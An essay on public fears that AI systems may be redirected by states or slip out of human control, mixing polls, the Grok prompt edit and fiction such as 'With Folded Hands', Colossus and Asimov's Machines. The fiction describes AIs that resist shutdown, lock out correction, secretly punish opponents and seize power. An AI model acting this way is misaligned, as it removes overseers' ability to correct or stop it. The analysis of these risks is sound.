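# Public fear of AI systems that a state can reprogram or that people can no longer control

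## Two fears about a system that works

Many people distrust AI systems in medicine and government, often even after learning that the systems work well. A health ministry, for example, might run a diagnostic system that reads scans and test results and makes fewer errors than the country's doctors. The ministry also writes the rules on which patients the system flags and who receives the results, and it can change those rules overnight. A patient may believe the error figures and still refuse to use the system.

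Error, redirection and loss of control are separate worries, and any of them could lie behind the refusal. An error is a wrong result from a system that is doing its intended job, such as missing a tumour that the scan shows. Redirection happens when whoever controls a working system changes what it does or whom it serves. The ministry might have it pass the names of patients with HIV to the police, or move party members up the transplant list. Loss of control means that the system acts beyond what anyone authorised, and the people responsible cannot reliably stop or correct it. A program that only labels scans has few ways to do this. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, has many more. It could order tests and rewrite records, and carry on after a doctor had told it to stop.

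Accuracy figures show how one version of the system did on past cases, but not who can change it next month. They are also a poor way to detect tampering. Suppose the system errs in 3% of a million cases and the ministry makes it misdiagnose 100 chosen journalists. The error rate rises to 3.01% at most, which is too small a change for anyone monitoring it to notice.

So repeating the error figures may not address a distrustful patient's concern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, suggests that trust in diagnostic AI may come from trust in the health system as well as from perceived accuracy. If so, someone who distrusts the ministry has a reason to distrust its software, however good it is.

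The two fears also call for opposite safeguards. Making a system impossible to alter prevents anyone from redirecting it, but also from correcting it. If officials can quickly override and retrain a system, loss of control becomes less likely but redirection becomes easier.

### How to change what a system does

The easiest way to reprogram such a system is to edit a rule or a database entry. Much medical and government software follows rules such as "if the patient meets these criteria, show this warning", and looks people up in a table. Anyone with write access can change a line, and any official with authority over that person can order the change. This is how officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou could turn the Covid health codes of protesting bank customers red. The person affected notices the result but usually cannot tell whether it was deliberate or a software error.

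Practice Fusion, a San Francisco supplier of electronic health records, did something like this for money. In January 2020 it admitted to a kickback scheme and agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that Practice Fusion solicited and received nearly $1 million from an opioid company for an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe the company's extended-release opioids. Drug companies helped set the criteria for when a doctor would see an alert, and the alerts did not always match accepted medical standards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. A doctor who sees such an alert cannot tell who paid for it. A state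 would have other motives, but it could use the same method.

Chatbots and other systems that run on a language model have a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user types anything. It is plain text, so anyone at the operator with access can rewrite it in minutes without knowing machine learning. On 14 May 2025 someone did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change "unauthorized", as it had after an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed xAI's review process and that the company promised to add checks and publish its prompts.

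Users did notice that one. The statements had nothing to do with their questions, yet the episode lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. A subtler instruction, such as one to steer patients over 70 towards the cheaper treatment, would produce answers that always fit the question, and users would probably miss it. Publishing the prompts helps if the published text is the one in use, but outsiders mostly have to take that on trust.

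Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an already trained model, usually by adjusting its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It requires example cases with the desired answers, some computing power, and either the weights or a supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service. That puts it within reach of the developer, some of its customers and, if the developer has released the weights, anyone who downloads them. Fine-tuning leaves no line of text that would show a tester what changed, so the tester has to give the old and new versions the same cases and compare their answers. If the new behaviour appears only for patients from one region, the test has to include patients from that region.

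A supplier can make any of these changes at every hospital at once by pushing an update, perhaps because a state has compelled it to. Hospital staff may see only a new version number, or not even that if the service runs on the supplier's servers. Medical-device regulators often require suppliers to report certain changes, which is a safeguard unless the regulator answers to the ministry that wanted the change.

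The usage policy, the contractual terms on what customers may use a supplier's model for, can also change while the software stays the same. The supplier writes these terms, but a large enough customer can press for new ones. If the supplier removes a clause against police use, the same diagnostic system, with the same error rate, can be used for a purpose its patients never agreed to. Using data or a system for a purpose other than the one it was gathered or built for is usually called function creep. The patients are not parties to the contract and are unlikely to notice the change unless somebody publishes the contract.

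### What the risk would have to be

If patients mostly cannot detect redirection, they have to guess how likely it is. It helps to know which guess would tip the balance.

Every number in this example is an invention. A system serves N = 1,000,000 patients a year. It errs in 3% of cases where doctors err in 5%, so it makes 30,000 errors instead of 50,000 and avoids 20,000 a year. Let p be the probability that in a given year a controller turns the system against M = 100,000 people, and let s be the harm to each of them, measured in medical errors. At s = 1 the harm is as bad as one ordinary error, and at s = 10 it is ten times as bad. The system is better on balance only if

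20,000 > p × M × s

The break-even p is then 20,000 / 100,000 = 20% at s = 1, and 2% at s = 10.

A government with a 20% chance each year of using its diagnostic system against a tenth of the patients would be a very bad government, and most people would not believe this of their own. But many people could believe the chance was 2% without being paranoid, and losing one's liberty may well be worse than ten medical errors. Better accuracy raises the threshold less than one might expect. A system that made no errors would avoid 50,000 errors a year, which would raise the break-even p at s = 10 from 2% to 5%.

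Wider reliance increases both the benefit and the possible harm, so it does not settle the matter either. With 2,000,000 patients the system avoids 40,000 errors, but a controller who can reach one patient in ten can now reach 200,000, and the break-even p stays the same. The balance could also worsen. A system everyone depends on is more tempting to seize, so p may rise, and after some years few doctors may be left who can make the diagnosis without it, so s may rise too.

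The sum also assumes that a controller would spread the harm evenly over the population, which a real one would not do. A member of a minority who is sure to be among the 100,000 if it happens gains two percentage points of accuracy and risks p × s. Her break-even p is 2% at s = 1 and 0.2% at s = 10, a tenth of the figures for the population as a whole. She can therefore disagree with the ministry's statistician about whether she should use the system, even if they agree on every number.

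Loss of control fits the inequality less well. One can assign it a p, but no controller picks the targets, so M could be anyone the system reaches, and perhaps nobody can end the harm.

But a state can also give orders to human doctors, and Soviet psychiatrists did confine dissidents on false diagnoses. A fair comparison therefore needs a second probability, q, that the ministry would get the same result through doctors. The system is better if 20,000 > (p − q) × M × s, which is always true when p and q are equal.

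Doctors, however, can refuse or leak, and the ministry would have to instruct a great many of them to harm 100,000 patients. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that it needs 1,000 doctors and that each has a 1% chance of talking to a journalist. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If five engineers can make the same change in software, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 95%. Real doctors do not decide independently, and fear spreads, so the true gap is surely smaller. The Soviet practice went on for decades, but p probably still exceeds q in most countries because fewer people have to agree. Requiring several people outside the ministry to approve each change would bring p back down.

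### How pollsters measure the unease

How many people hold these fears? Most of the evidence comes from polls, and the numbers depend heavily on how the pollster asked.

The biggest difference is between offering a list of answers and asking an open question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that the American polling organisation ran after the 2008 presidential election, asking people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of the people offered a short list, 58% chose the economy. Of those asked without a list, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that the list did not contain.

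AI polls show the same gap, only wider. Misinformation makes a good test case:

- Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a US poll with prompted risks, has 86% at least somewhat concerned about it.
- Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, had the pollster YouGov show 51,993 Americans a list of 20 harms to flag and then rate. 52% were worried about misinformation.
- In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), respondents gave the main reason for their view in their own words. 57% rated the risks to society as high, and 18% of those wrote about AI's effect on accurate information. That comes to about 10% of all adults.

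Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. A list reminds people of worries and lets them tick as many as they like, while the open question records whatever worry comes to mind first. But Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* points out that many people skip open questions and that the quality of the remaining answers varies widely.

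The polls offer less evidence about fears of redirection and loss of control. In the open answers, 17% of those who saw high risks wrote about people's ability to control AI, again about one adult in ten. But the answer that Pew Research Center quotes under this heading comes from a man who expects society to regulate AI too slowly, which is not quite the same as fearing a system that nobody can stop. Redirection by a state is not among the main themes in those answers. Anthropic's list includes surveillance, which comes closer, and Americans cited criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". That suggests they fear the people in charge of AI more than AI itself, though the result rests on one list from a company that sells AI.

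In that survey, 64% worry about job loss and 48% hope for cures. Respondents could flag any number of fears but only three hopes, so the gap doesn't show that fear outweighs hope. Anthropic itself warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the answers to the same question for every year since 2021: 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, so the large amount of AI news in 2026 doesn't seem to explain that year's figure. Among adults under 30, however, the share kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

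The small changes since 2023 are about as large as chance would produce. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview of the research, put the margin of error at around three points for a proper random sample of 1,000. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026 and about as many in June and July. Samples of that size can detect a large change within the year, but not one of two points.

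Pollsters also make the public seem more certain than it is, because only 11% of the AI survey questions in the database Dreksler and colleagues used offer "I don't know" as an answer. Around 4% of respondents tell pollsters that lizardmen control the world, so very small percentages deserve little weight.

In the same database, 88% of questions concern what people know or believe about AI, and 7% concern behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues warn that support for a use of AI does not show that someone intends to use it. Unease is not a reliable sign that someone will stay away either, since most Americans under 30 say they use chatbots. Anthropic found that 56% of its respondents worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of these worried respondents would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of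 the unworried.

Biały and colleagues therefore distinguish trust from acceptance, meaning willingness to use a system. Patients will benefit from the lower error rate of the ministry's diagnostic system only if they are willing to use it, and the polls measure that willingness badly. Experiments that ask patients to choose between a doctor and a machine measure it better.

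## Two stories about machines that do their job: "With Folded Hands" and Colossus

Both fears are older than the polls about them. The American science fiction writer Jack Williamson explored them in a 1947 story, as did the British novelist D. F. Jones in 1966. In both stories, the machines work properly and do the job their builders set. The trouble starts because the builders, afraid that somebody would misuse the machines, made sure nobody could interfere with them.

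### "With Folded Hands"

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop selling humanoids, small black robots all controlled by a single computer, the Central, on a distant planet. Everything they do follows one directive: "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm."

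Most buyers would want that, but the humanoids apply it without limit. If serving people means doing every task for them, nobody needs a job, so the humanoid that calls on Underhill the next morning asks him to sign over his property in return for its service. When humanoids rebuild his house, they leave off the doorknobs because opening doors is also a task. He protests that he wants to get into the bathroom without calling for help, and the humanoid replies that he has no need to open doors.

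The humanoids also stop Underhill from doing things that might harm him. Driving is dangerous, so in future every car will have a humanoid at the wheel. The household unit doesn't want him to shave himself, presumably because razors cut. One humanoid mentions as a benefit that the town can do without police once humanoids supervise everyone. Kirkus Reviews' notice of a 1996 reissue of *The Humanoids* describes the end state as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

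The humanoids' obedience is mostly politeness. They accept Underhill's refusal to sign and never forge his signature, but the refusal doesn't save his agency. The bank, now staffed by humanoids, files for his bankruptcy, and a humanoid wrecking crew knocks down the agency under a court order.

The one apparent safeguard is a humanoid's assurance to Underhill that it can injure a person only to prevent a greater injury to somebody else. But the humanoids decide what counts as an injury, and they include unhappiness. By that standard, they should remove a painful memory, and opposition is a worse harm because anyone who obstructs the service endangers everyone it protects.

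Underhill learns this from Sledge, an elderly lodger whom his wife has taken in and who invented the humanoids. Sledge tells his story in a scene that Moskowitz reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*. He had designed military robots on his home planet, and his discovery in physics gave its armies a weapon that killed almost everyone there. He then wanted robots to clear the rubble, and he tried to fix their commands permanently so that nobody could use them for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers were already demanding unrestricted robots to loot other planets, so he fled to a dead continent, where he built the Central and designed it to protect itself against all human meddling.

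The lock works, even against Sledge. He was still improving the humanoids when a man came to kill him, and he only then began to see what they had done elsewhere. By the time he meets Underhill, he has been running from them for nearly fifty years. All he has left is an exemption that bars them from helping or hindering him unless he asks.

The two men build a weapon to destroy the Central from a distance, but it fails. In the ending, as Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* summarises it, the humanoids find that Sledge has a brain tumour, which they say explains his hostility, and they operate. He wakes up cheerful and believes that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill understands what has happened, and on the drive home he assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. He folds his hands on his knees because there is nothing left to do with them.

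The radio version was blunter. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a review of that adaptation, describes the humanoids lobotomising dissenters into passive acceptance. Listeners would not have found this far-fetched, since lobotomy was a respectable treatment at the time and its inventor won a Nobel Prize in 1949. The tumour operation in the printed story is more disturbing because it removes Sledge's opposition and discredits everything he said before it. Sledge himself then confirms the diagnosis, which dissidents confined by Soviet psychiatrists rarely did. With opposition removed this way, a pollster visiting Two Rivers a year later would find almost everyone satisfied.

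In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, McCaffery (1991) asked Williamson where the fear of benevolent machines in "With Folded Hands" came from. Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people suspect that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. He also said it grew out of an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat and radiation that would kill a man, and in his notes he described the theme as a perfect machine that proves perfectly destructive.

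His second answer concerned his childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers and mountain lions and kept him too long in a crib that his father had built. He said that he came to distrust benevolent protection but could not hate his protectors, because he loved them. Williamson noticed this connection only when he looked back at the story much later, so it is weaker evidence than the notes of what he intended in 1947. But it fits the plot better than the bomb does, because Underhill's wife adores the humanoid that cooks dinner and does her hair.

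McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes restrictive, from seat belts to government intervention, and Williamson agreed. But that reading leaves out that nobody in Two Rivers can repeal the directive, whereas children outgrow their cribs and voters can repeal a seat-belt law. Williamson did not want people to give up technology, and he told McCaffery that they had become too pessimistic about it.

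Williamson also described his planned ending for the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1948), in which the humanoids brainwash everyone and the reader sees the result from the perspective of people who now think they are happy. John W. Campbell, the editor of Astounding, wanted human psychic powers to defeat the machines instead. The published ending was so ambiguous that, as Williamson recalled, no two of some fifty newspaper reviewers read the book the same way. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the story. Readers may well disagree about a character who says he is happy after a machine has altered his mind, because his own report is now weak evidence.

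### Colossus

In Jones's novel *Colossus*, set in the 1990s, a government itself hands control of North America's nuclear weapons to a computer. Charles Forbin, the chief designer, has just finished the machine when the story begins. Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps most of the plot. The characters have a sensible reason for almost everything they do.

The President wants a computer in control because it has no emotions and will not panic or lose its temper in a crisis. His government expects this to make the world safer. An enemy who faces an automatic response also cannot hope that the President will lose his nerve. The President is glad to be rid of the burden, too. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President goes ahead.

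The builders make Colossus impossible to switch off for the same reason. If somebody could switch it off, an enemy could threaten or bribe that person, and the deterrent would be only as reliable as his loyalty. The builders have reason to worry, since in the novel one of the project's leading mathematicians is a Soviet spy. They put the machine deep inside the Rocky Mountains and make the handover irreversible. In the film it also has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

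Colossus soon reports that another such system exists. The Soviet Union has built a counterpart called Guardian, and Colossus asks for a direct line to it. Forbin thinks the request fits a defence machine's mission, the President in the film hopes to learn what Guardian can do, and the Soviets also agree to the link. The machines start with elementary arithmetic and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody on either side can follow. Both governments grow worried about their military secrets and jointly cut the line.

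That is the first attempt to correct Colossus, and it comes too late. The machines demand the line back, and when the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the governments hurriedly reconnect the line and Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Washington then tells the press that a test went wrong and Moscow blames a meteorite, so the public doesn't learn that the governments have lost control of their weapons.

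Colossus has no hands, so it makes people carry out its orders by threatening many more people. In the film, Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer because the machines will otherwise launch a missile at Moscow. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant surveillance. He persuades it to leave him alone at night with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages to the rest of his team.

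Under cover of maintenance, technicians begin replacing the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes, a job that should take three years. Meanwhile, the programmers try to overload the machine with a doctored test program. Colossus notices and has guards shoot the men responsible. It has also known about the fake triggers, and it kills thousands of people by detonating two missiles, one in each country, as a warning not to interfere.

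In return it offers an end to war. In a worldwide broadcast it gives humanity the choice between "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It promises Forbin a new age of human achievement under its absolute rule. It also plans an even larger computer, and everyone on Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel) has to move out to make room for it. Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it in time. The film closes with his answer, "Never!" The novel ends on "Never?", which is bleaker because people may eventually come to accept Colossus without the surgery that the humanoids use.

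Colossus is doing its job if the job was to prevent war. If the job was to defend North America, it fails badly when it sets off a nuclear weapon there. The builders apparently never settled which of the two they meant. Either way, nobody authorised Colossus to rule the world and nobody can stop it, so this is a clear case of loss of control. The humanoids are a less clear case, because Sledge did authorise them to guard people from harm but had not worked out how much that would cover.

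The film did badly at the box office. It cost $2 million, opened in a single New York cinema in May 1970 without publicity and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, then released it in Los Angeles in August under a longer title. A run on 37 screens in and around New York in October brought in a disappointing $150,000. The trade paper Variety recorded $308,828 in takings, about 15% of the budget, but it tracked only some cinemas.

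Critics were kinder to the film. Vincent Canby of the New York Times found it unpretentious and full of surprising moments of humour and intelligence. Dave Kehr of the Chicago Reader thought the script literate but the ending ineffective. The film was nominated for a Hugo, the main science fiction award, and in 1980 the magazine Cinefantastique ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. Still, few people can have come to fear computers from seeing it in a cinema. *WarGames* and the Terminator films, with their defence network Skynet, later took similar premises to much larger audiences.

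### What a lock costs

Both stories rest on a dilemma that the health ministry would face too. If a system is locked so that a bad government can't redirect it, a good government can't correct it either. The plots aren't evidence about real machines, since a writer can make a fictional machine do anything.

Suppose the builders lock the ministry's diagnostic system, and after ten years doctors discover that a drug it recommends damages the kidneys. An honest minister cannot change the recommendation. If the system does not defend itself as the Central does, he can tell hospitals to stop using it, but patients then lose the benefit of its accurate diagnoses.

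Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. A system will run for 50 years, and there is a 10% chance that its instructions contain a serious mistake that comes to light only in use. Each year under the mistake does one unit of harm, and so does each year in which a government misuses the system. If nobody can alter it, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. If people can alter it, they fix the mistake within a year, which leaves 0.1 units. But a bad government may now come to power, with probability c over the whole period, and misuse the system for five years until it falls. Locking is the better choice only if

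5c + 0.1 > 5

which means that c has to exceed 98%. On these numbers hardly any country should lock its systems.

The sum leaves out something important, however. A government that can alter the system can also lock it, with its own instructions inside. The misuse then continues after the government has fallen. If such a government arrives halfway through, it does 25 units of harm instead of 5, and the condition becomes

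25c + 0.1 > 5

Now a chance of about 20% is enough to make locking the better choice. Many countries have had a worse record than that over at least one 50-year period.

So the most dangerous power may be the power to make a change permanent. A state could let officials alter a system but have every alteration lapse after a year unless several independent bodies renew it. That would deal with much of the problem on both sides, but a bad government may take control of those bodies, and good officials will sometimes be slow to renew a change that patients need.

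Permission to alter a machine is also of little use if the machine can punish people for trying. In *Colossus*, the leaders of both superpowers agree to cut the line, but this doesn't help them because the machines already control the missiles. They needed to secure the ability to correct Colossus before they armed it.

Sledge also fixed the directive before any humanoid had served a household, when he knew least about its effects. He had just seen a planet destroyed by its own armies, and he designed the directive to prevent that kind of disaster.

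### Asimov's case for the machines

Isaac Asimov was more hopeful. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines manage the world economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. The Machines obey his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The law's wording is very close to that of the humanoids' directive.

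Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed some small failures. The steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines and has influential members in industry. He thinks the whole system is in danger if these members are ignoring the Machines' instructions, so he wants to outlaw the Society.

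Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him not to bother. The Machines know that some people disobey and allow for it in their next instructions. The failures are deliberate, and each one makes an opponent of the Machines lose a little money or an important post without seriously harming anybody. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and because humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves first. They do not explain any of this because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

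Byerley objects that humanity has then lost any say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because economic and social forces that nobody understood, along with the fortunes of war, had always decided what happened. She adds that at least the Machines understand them.

This argument is better than it may look, because fear of losing control assumes that people had control to begin with. A worker who lost his job in the slump of the 1930s might have doubted that. Asimov's Machines also interfere far less than the humanoids. People keep their cars and door knobs, and even the Machines' enemies only end up in less important jobs. Most people would surely choose this world over the one Colossus runs, and many might choose it over their own.

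The Machines also deal well with the bad government. No faction can redirect them, because they work around disobedience before it does damage. If a politician seized power over a region, his orders to the factories would have little effect.

The Machines do much worse on correction. Byerley, who seems to be a good ruler, is trying to find out whether the system has gone wrong, but his only evidence is a series of small errors. Calvin explains them as part of a benevolent plan, but they would look the same if the Machines were faulty, and her explanation could cover larger errors just as easily. The reader accepts it because Asimov wrote the story so that Calvin is right. Byerley would need a way to check her explanation, which the Machines have decided not to give him.

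The Machines harm people for opposing them. The harm is mild, but a demoted engineer cannot tell whether he was unlucky or was punished for his opinions. A government that did this to its opponents through the tax office would cause a scandal. Calvin would answer that the Machines, unlike a government, really do know what is good for humanity, but Sledge believed much the same about the humanoids while he was building them.

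So Asimov's Machines are a fortunate case of the same dilemma, in which somebody has locked in the right instructions. The humanoids and the Machines start from nearly the same rule but interpret harm differently. The humanoids count even a razor cut as harm, while the Machines consider humanity as a whole and let people take small risks such as shaving. A builder would have to know beforehand which interpretation a machine would adopt.

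Asimov's other famous computer, Multivac, is easier for people to reach in most of its stories. A government runs it, usually deep underground, and human specialists feed it data and interpret its output. In "Franchise" (1955), it questions a single representative American and works out from his answers who would have won each election. He cannot check how it interpreted them. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), it has had to deal with everyone's problems for so long that it secretly arranges its own destruction.

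"The Machine That Won the War" (1961) is about well-meaning people who redirect a machine. Earth has won a long war, and the public credits the strategic calculations of the computer Multivac. Three of the men responsible privately confess to each other. The chief programmer did not trust the data, so he changed them by guesswork before he entered them. The man who interpreted the results did not trust the machine, so he altered those too. The head of the government trusted neither of them and made his most important decisions by tossing a coin.

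All three meant well, and Earth won. But anyone in their position could have used the same method to change Multivac for bad reasons, and the public would still have given Multivac the credit.

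## Films that reached presidents: WarGames and Mission: Impossible

*WarGames* (1983) and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) had far larger audiences than the film of *Colossus*. Ronald Reagan saw the first and Joe Biden saw the second, and each later signed an order about computers. Journalists have given the films some of the credit, and the case for this is good for *WarGames* but weak for *Mission: Impossible*. It is harder to establish whether such films also change what ordinary people fear, and the effect may be smaller than frequent mentions of the Terminator suggest.

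### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opens with a drill in which many Air Force officers refuse to turn the keys that launch nuclear missiles. Much as the President does in *Colossus*, the military decides that people are too unreliable. It gives control of the launch to WOPR, a computer that runs war simulations around the clock. David, a Seattle teenager, reaches WOPR by accident while dialling phone numbers in search of a games company. He guesses a password that its designer left in the system and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War.

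WOPR does not distinguish the game from a real war. It shows the air defence command a Soviet attack that isn't happening, then searches for the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. Nobody dares to disconnect it, because the missiles will launch if it goes dead. In the end David and the designer get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it applies the lesson to nuclear war. The film cost $12 million and took about $125 million worldwide.

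Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he met cabinet members and congressmen at the White House. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* describes how he put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film and, since nobody had, summarised the plot at length.

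Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), which is also the source for the other two accounts, the question set off a series of memos and studies across several agencies. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

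A week is hardly enough time to inspect the military's computers, so Vessey probably asked people who already knew the answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, was one of several who did. He had chaired a Pentagon task force that gave a similar warning to the film's in 1970, thirteen years before Reagan watched it, about the risks of letting many users share a computer remotely. The scriptwriters had consulted Ware, who assured them that a secure military computer might well have an outside line so that staff could work from home at weekends. The Pentagon had also set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981.

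WarGames made the president ask a direct question that his officials had to answer, which probably brought the directive forward. Real intruders would soon have forced officials to act even without the film. That same summer, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and at a cancer hospital in New York.

The directive that WarGames prompted also addressed only half of the film's plot. It covered intruders and eavesdroppers, but not whether a computer should be able to launch missiles. It also created a new worry, because it gave the NSA, a military intelligence agency, a leading role in protecting civilian government computers. Congress thought this gave the agency too much power over civilian data, and in 1987, four years after the film came out, it passed a law that moved the job to a civilian standards bureau.

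### The Entity and Biden's order

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, an escaped AI program that a state built as a cyberweapon. In the opening minutes, it sinks a submarine and kills the crew. It can alter any digital information, and The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* describes it as using this ability to try to take over global politics.

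The governments in the film know that the Entity is out of control, but most of them want to own it rather than destroy it, because whoever commands it could decide what everybody else sees on their screens. They compete for the two halves of a key that leads to its original code. The agent Ethan Hunt, played by Tom Cruise, thinks nobody should have the Entity, which makes him an enemy of his own government too. The plot combines the two fears, because a state has lost control of a system and other states respond by trying to redirect it to serve themselves.

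In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity seizes one nuclear arsenal after another, and the American president has to decide whether to strike first. Hunt's team traps the program on a storage drive, which Hunt keeps, so no state gets control of it. The audience is happy with this because it has spent eight films learning to trust Hunt, but one unelected man now has the most dangerous program in the world.

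Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, 2023).

Fortune (2023) overstated Reed's remark when it claimed that the film "helped inspire" the order, and the A.V. Club's headline overstated it further. Reed was describing a president who was probably already worried, and the dates fit this reading. Biden told civil society advocates in San Francisco in June to take as long as they needed to brief him on AI, and the film did not open until July. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed the subject at two meetings.

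Biden seems to have been most alarmed by AI fakes. According to Reed, he saw fake AI images of himself and his dog, and heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that this led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated material, and that he also wanted to protect older Americans from phone scams that imitate a relative. His executive order told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labels and watermarks. It also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. That requirement is closer to the film's theme, but it built on voluntary commitments the White House had already obtained from the companies. All of this can be explained without the film. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

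### Dominance and uprising

For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They also hope AI will give them power over others ("dominance") but fear it will turn against them ("uprising").

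Control links each hope for AI to its matching fear. In the last pair, dominance and uprising, a country that builds intelligent weapons to dominate its enemies has also built weapons that could turn against it. The Entity, the AI in Mission: Impossible, is an almost perfect example.

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of how far the British public shares these ideas. It covered 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents rated one statement for each hope and fear, giving their feelings about it and its likelihood on scales from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of respondents at the ends of those scales for the four best-known ideas.

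| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease (AI does more of our tasks) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (AI replaces people) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance (AI strengthens our military) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (computers become more powerful than us) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Cave and Dihal had classed dominance as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned as excited, even though the statement was about "our military power". Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents may not identify with their own military or may feel they have no control over it. That would be close to a fear of redirection, though the survey didn't measure this fear directly. None of the eight statements described a government using a working system against its own citizens.

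The uprising figures are based only on the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which someone could think likely without expecting a revolt. Between 20% and 23% of each age group thought that computers gaining this power would affect them personally in their lifetime.

About 62% said they could not influence how AI develops. Asked why, some blamed companies that go ahead regardless, and others blamed politicians. One wrote that "AI will be influenced by Government not man in street". These answers fit Anthropic's American survey, which suggested that people worry a good deal about whoever is in charge of AI.

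### Citing a film and being changed by one

Skynet is the best-known fictional case of people losing control of an AI. In the Terminator films, this American defence computer starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down, then builds robots to kill the survivors. Journalists use the name as shorthand in articles about military AI, such as Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, and a respondent to an October 2026 poll cited the film. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator* (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018).

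Ordinary people use such films to explain what they mean. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. For many, the first image of the bad future came from *The Terminator*. About a third named a film instead of describing what they meant, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images evidently reach people who don't seek them out.

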